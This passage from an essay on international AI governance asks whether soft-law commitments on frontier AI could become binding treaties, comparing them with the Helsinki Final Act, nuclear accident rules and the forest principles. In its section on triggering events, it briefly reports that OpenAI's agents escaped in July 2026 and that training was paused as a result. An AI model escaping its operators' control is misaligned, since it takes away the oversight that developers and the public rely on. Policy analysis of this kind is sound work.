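Czechoslovakia had the best-known dissidents who relied on the Final Act, but Poland had larger debts and made more concessions. Linkage seems to have mattered a great deal where a government did not want to change. It was unnecessary where a rule already suited everyone, as with warnings of nuclear accidents, and it was largely missing from the failed forest talks.

The United States has things that China wants, above all advanced chips and access to American models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes how access to models became an issue that year. In April Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It let selected organisations use the model to strengthen their defences, and the programme grew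 to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. As of July, the American government allowed only approved users in the United States to use Mythos 5, a later version.

Yet MacCarthy and Schonander advise against using this leverage. They want the two governments to exchange technical practices, such as ways of testing models, and keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. Each side would adopt safeguards for its own reasons, without asking for anything in return. They point to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, where the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade.

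Their advice may keep the talks going, but it gives up what was probably the strongest source of pressure in the Helsinki process. Some people who want more from the talks partly agree with it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants constraints on AI development in both countries but would also leave export controls out. There is good reason for this caution, because chips sold to China in return for restraint would increase its ability to build the models in question, whereas Western credit bought exit permits and amnesties without giving the East more of what the West wanted to limit.

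Linkage can also weaken voluntary limits. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist the pressure.

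### A committed state sponsor

A committed sponsor may be necessary for hardening but is not sufficient, since forests and state conduct in cyberspace have had sponsors and still have no treaty. On AI, the EU sponsored binding rules for its own market, and several governments pressed for negotiations on autonomous weapons. But no major power is leading a campaign for a binding international agreement on the most capable AI models. The American government became more interested in oversight during 2026, mostly in voluntary forms. Chesterman notes that it arranged to examine frontier models before release, but companies take part voluntarily and the benchmarks are classified. Companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

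In a September letter, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, and described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). These legislators had already passed binding laws and were now asking for a voluntary agreement, presumably because a state can do little alone about a race between companies.

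Anthropic has partly taken on the sponsor's role. Amodei says it played a key part in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But it also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Amodei concedes the company could have handled this better. Anthropic has a mixed interest in the rules because it sells the technology, and as a company it cannot ratify a treaty.

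### A triggering event

Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The rule may hold for large institutions, but the Outer Space Treaty shows that it is too strong for treaties on a single subject. A crisis seems to help most when a draft is ready and the main powers lose little by accepting it.

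AI had several possible triggers in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement in April the turning point for talks between the United States and China, which the two leaders agreed to restart in May. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the escape as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 18 August the company said it would slow model development while overhauling its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). By late September, according to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to improve safety.

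No law required these changes, and the companies can reverse them. By early December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, no treaty like those that followed Chernobyl was close. The hacks did far less damage than a reactor explosion, and negotiators had no accepted draft to finish. It is also hard to say how much the incident caused. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared only a week after the disclosure, and collecting more than 1,200 signatures takes time, so its organisers had probably started earlier.

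### The states that matter

The Mine Ban Treaty shows that a treaty can exist without the great powers but cannot bind them. A limit on the most capable AI models would depend even more on the United States and China, because their companies build most of those models.

The US and China both supported the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and a UN resolution on AI in 2024. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy. But the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked Biden's executive order, an important part of the American material. Governments can also describe a danger in the same way and still disagree about who should bear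 the burden of reducing it. China did not join the governments' statement at Seoul, although one of its leading developers, Zhipu AI, joined the companies' commitments there.

The United States and China had more frequent contact on AI in 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China confirmed that they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

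US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Without a written text, the agreement does not even count as soft law, and critics in either country have no wording to quote.

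In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government considered this wise whatever the other did, so they only had to negotiate the timing and context of the announcement. The channel for incidents may be similar, since a warning requires little of the side giving it and each side may want one from the other. This channel looks like the best candidate for hardening in the way the nuclear conventions did. A limit on how capable models may become is closer to the cyber norms, because each side would have to give up something it wants.

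Chesterman observes that countries more able to deploy autonomous weapons were generally less willing to accept even non-binding limits on them. Chesterman also stresses that private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI. In the Global Digital Compact, governments promised to bring their own digital laws into line with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. The United States and China would still have to turn any agreement between them into a duty for the companies.

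### Time

Three of the six texts that hardened took 13 years or more to produce binding rules, and the other three took about three years or less. Time does not cause hardening, but a slow process requires the technology to stay recognisable until the process ends. Nuclear governance had this advantage because, as Floridi notes, nuclear capabilities developed over decades, which gave institutions time to catch up. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968, 12 and 23 years after the first nuclear explosions.

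AI capabilities change within months. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Models now score too high on Anthropic's best tests of whether they can automate research for those tests to be informative. A treaty drafted around the dangers of one generation of models could be out of date before enough countries ratify it.

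Soft law can harden quickly if a rule requires little of governments, as with nuclear accidents, or if willing states go ahead without the others, as with landmines. An agreement to report AI incidents might move that quickly. A binding limit on frontier models probably would not, because it would require a lot of governments and would have to include the main powers.

A commitment to slow AI development would be unusual because it would give other commitments more time to harden. "Pacing the Frontier", which was signed by employees, says society may need "the option to buy time". But such a commitment would itself need to come quickly, and it would depend heavily on participation and monitoring, two of the hardest conditions to meet.

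### Floridi's indicators on three past texts

The table applies Floridi's four indicators of iterative soft law to the Helsinki Final Act, the nuclear guidelines and the forest principles.

| Text | Review or sunset clause | Binding text to follow, with a timeline | Specific duties for identifiable actors | Monitoring or reporting duty | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, for military exercises | Tighter procedures and some changed conduct, no human rights treaty |
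| IAEA guidelines on nuclear accidents, 1985 | No | No | No | No, only advice on reporting | Binding convention in 1986 |
| Forest principles, 1992 | Yes | No | No | No | More talks, no treaty |

The Final Act had the most indicators but did not become a treaty, while the nuclear guidelines had the fewest and became one in under two years. Floridi's looser test, that a text with none of the four is almost certainly a substitute for binding rules, is therefore wrong about the guidelines. On a generous reading, their advice on reporting could count as one indicator, but that would only put them level with the forest principles. The stricter test, that all four are necessary, correctly predicts that the Final Act and the forest principles would not become treaties, but it is also wrong about the guidelines.

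Three texts are not enough to refute the indicators, and Floridi could reply that one should look beyond the text. The plan for a treaty existed outside the nuclear guidelines, as it did with the Universal Declaration, so the intentions of the governments involved may be a better guide to hardening than a document's clauses.

The indicators seem more useful for predicting pressure on conduct. The Final Act's specific duties gave critics commitments to cite, and its review meetings gave them a place to do so. By this standard, the companies' promises at Seoul look better than the governments' statement there, which Floridi classes as substitutive. The promises named the companies, set a deadline and required publication, and they resemble later law more than any other part of the summit does. The New Delhi declaration has none of the four indicators.

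### The eight conditions together

The table separates the two outcomes. Its judgements about AI apply to commitments on the most capable models, because easier subjects, such as warnings of incidents, meet more of the conditions.

| Condition | For becoming law | For changing conduct without law | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | Helpful | Probably necessary for outside pressure | Partly met: clear duties to publish, vague claims about risk |
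| Review meetings | Incidental | Helpful | Weak: regular summits, but no review of past promises |
| Monitors who can see the conduct | Helpful | Probably necessary for outside pressure | Partly met at a few American companies, mostly by permission |
| Linkage | Helpful where interests conflict | Very helpful with unwilling governments | Largely unused between the United States and China |
| Committed state sponsor | Probably necessary | Helpful | Met in the EU, missing for a global agreement |
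| Triggering event | Helpful if a draft is ready | Helpful | Partly met: companies slowed some work, no treaty followed |
| States that matter | Necessary for some subjects | Necessary where their conduct is the problem | Talks under way, no written limits |
| Enough time | Depends on the subject | Depends on the subject | Doubtful for costly limits, better for incident warnings |
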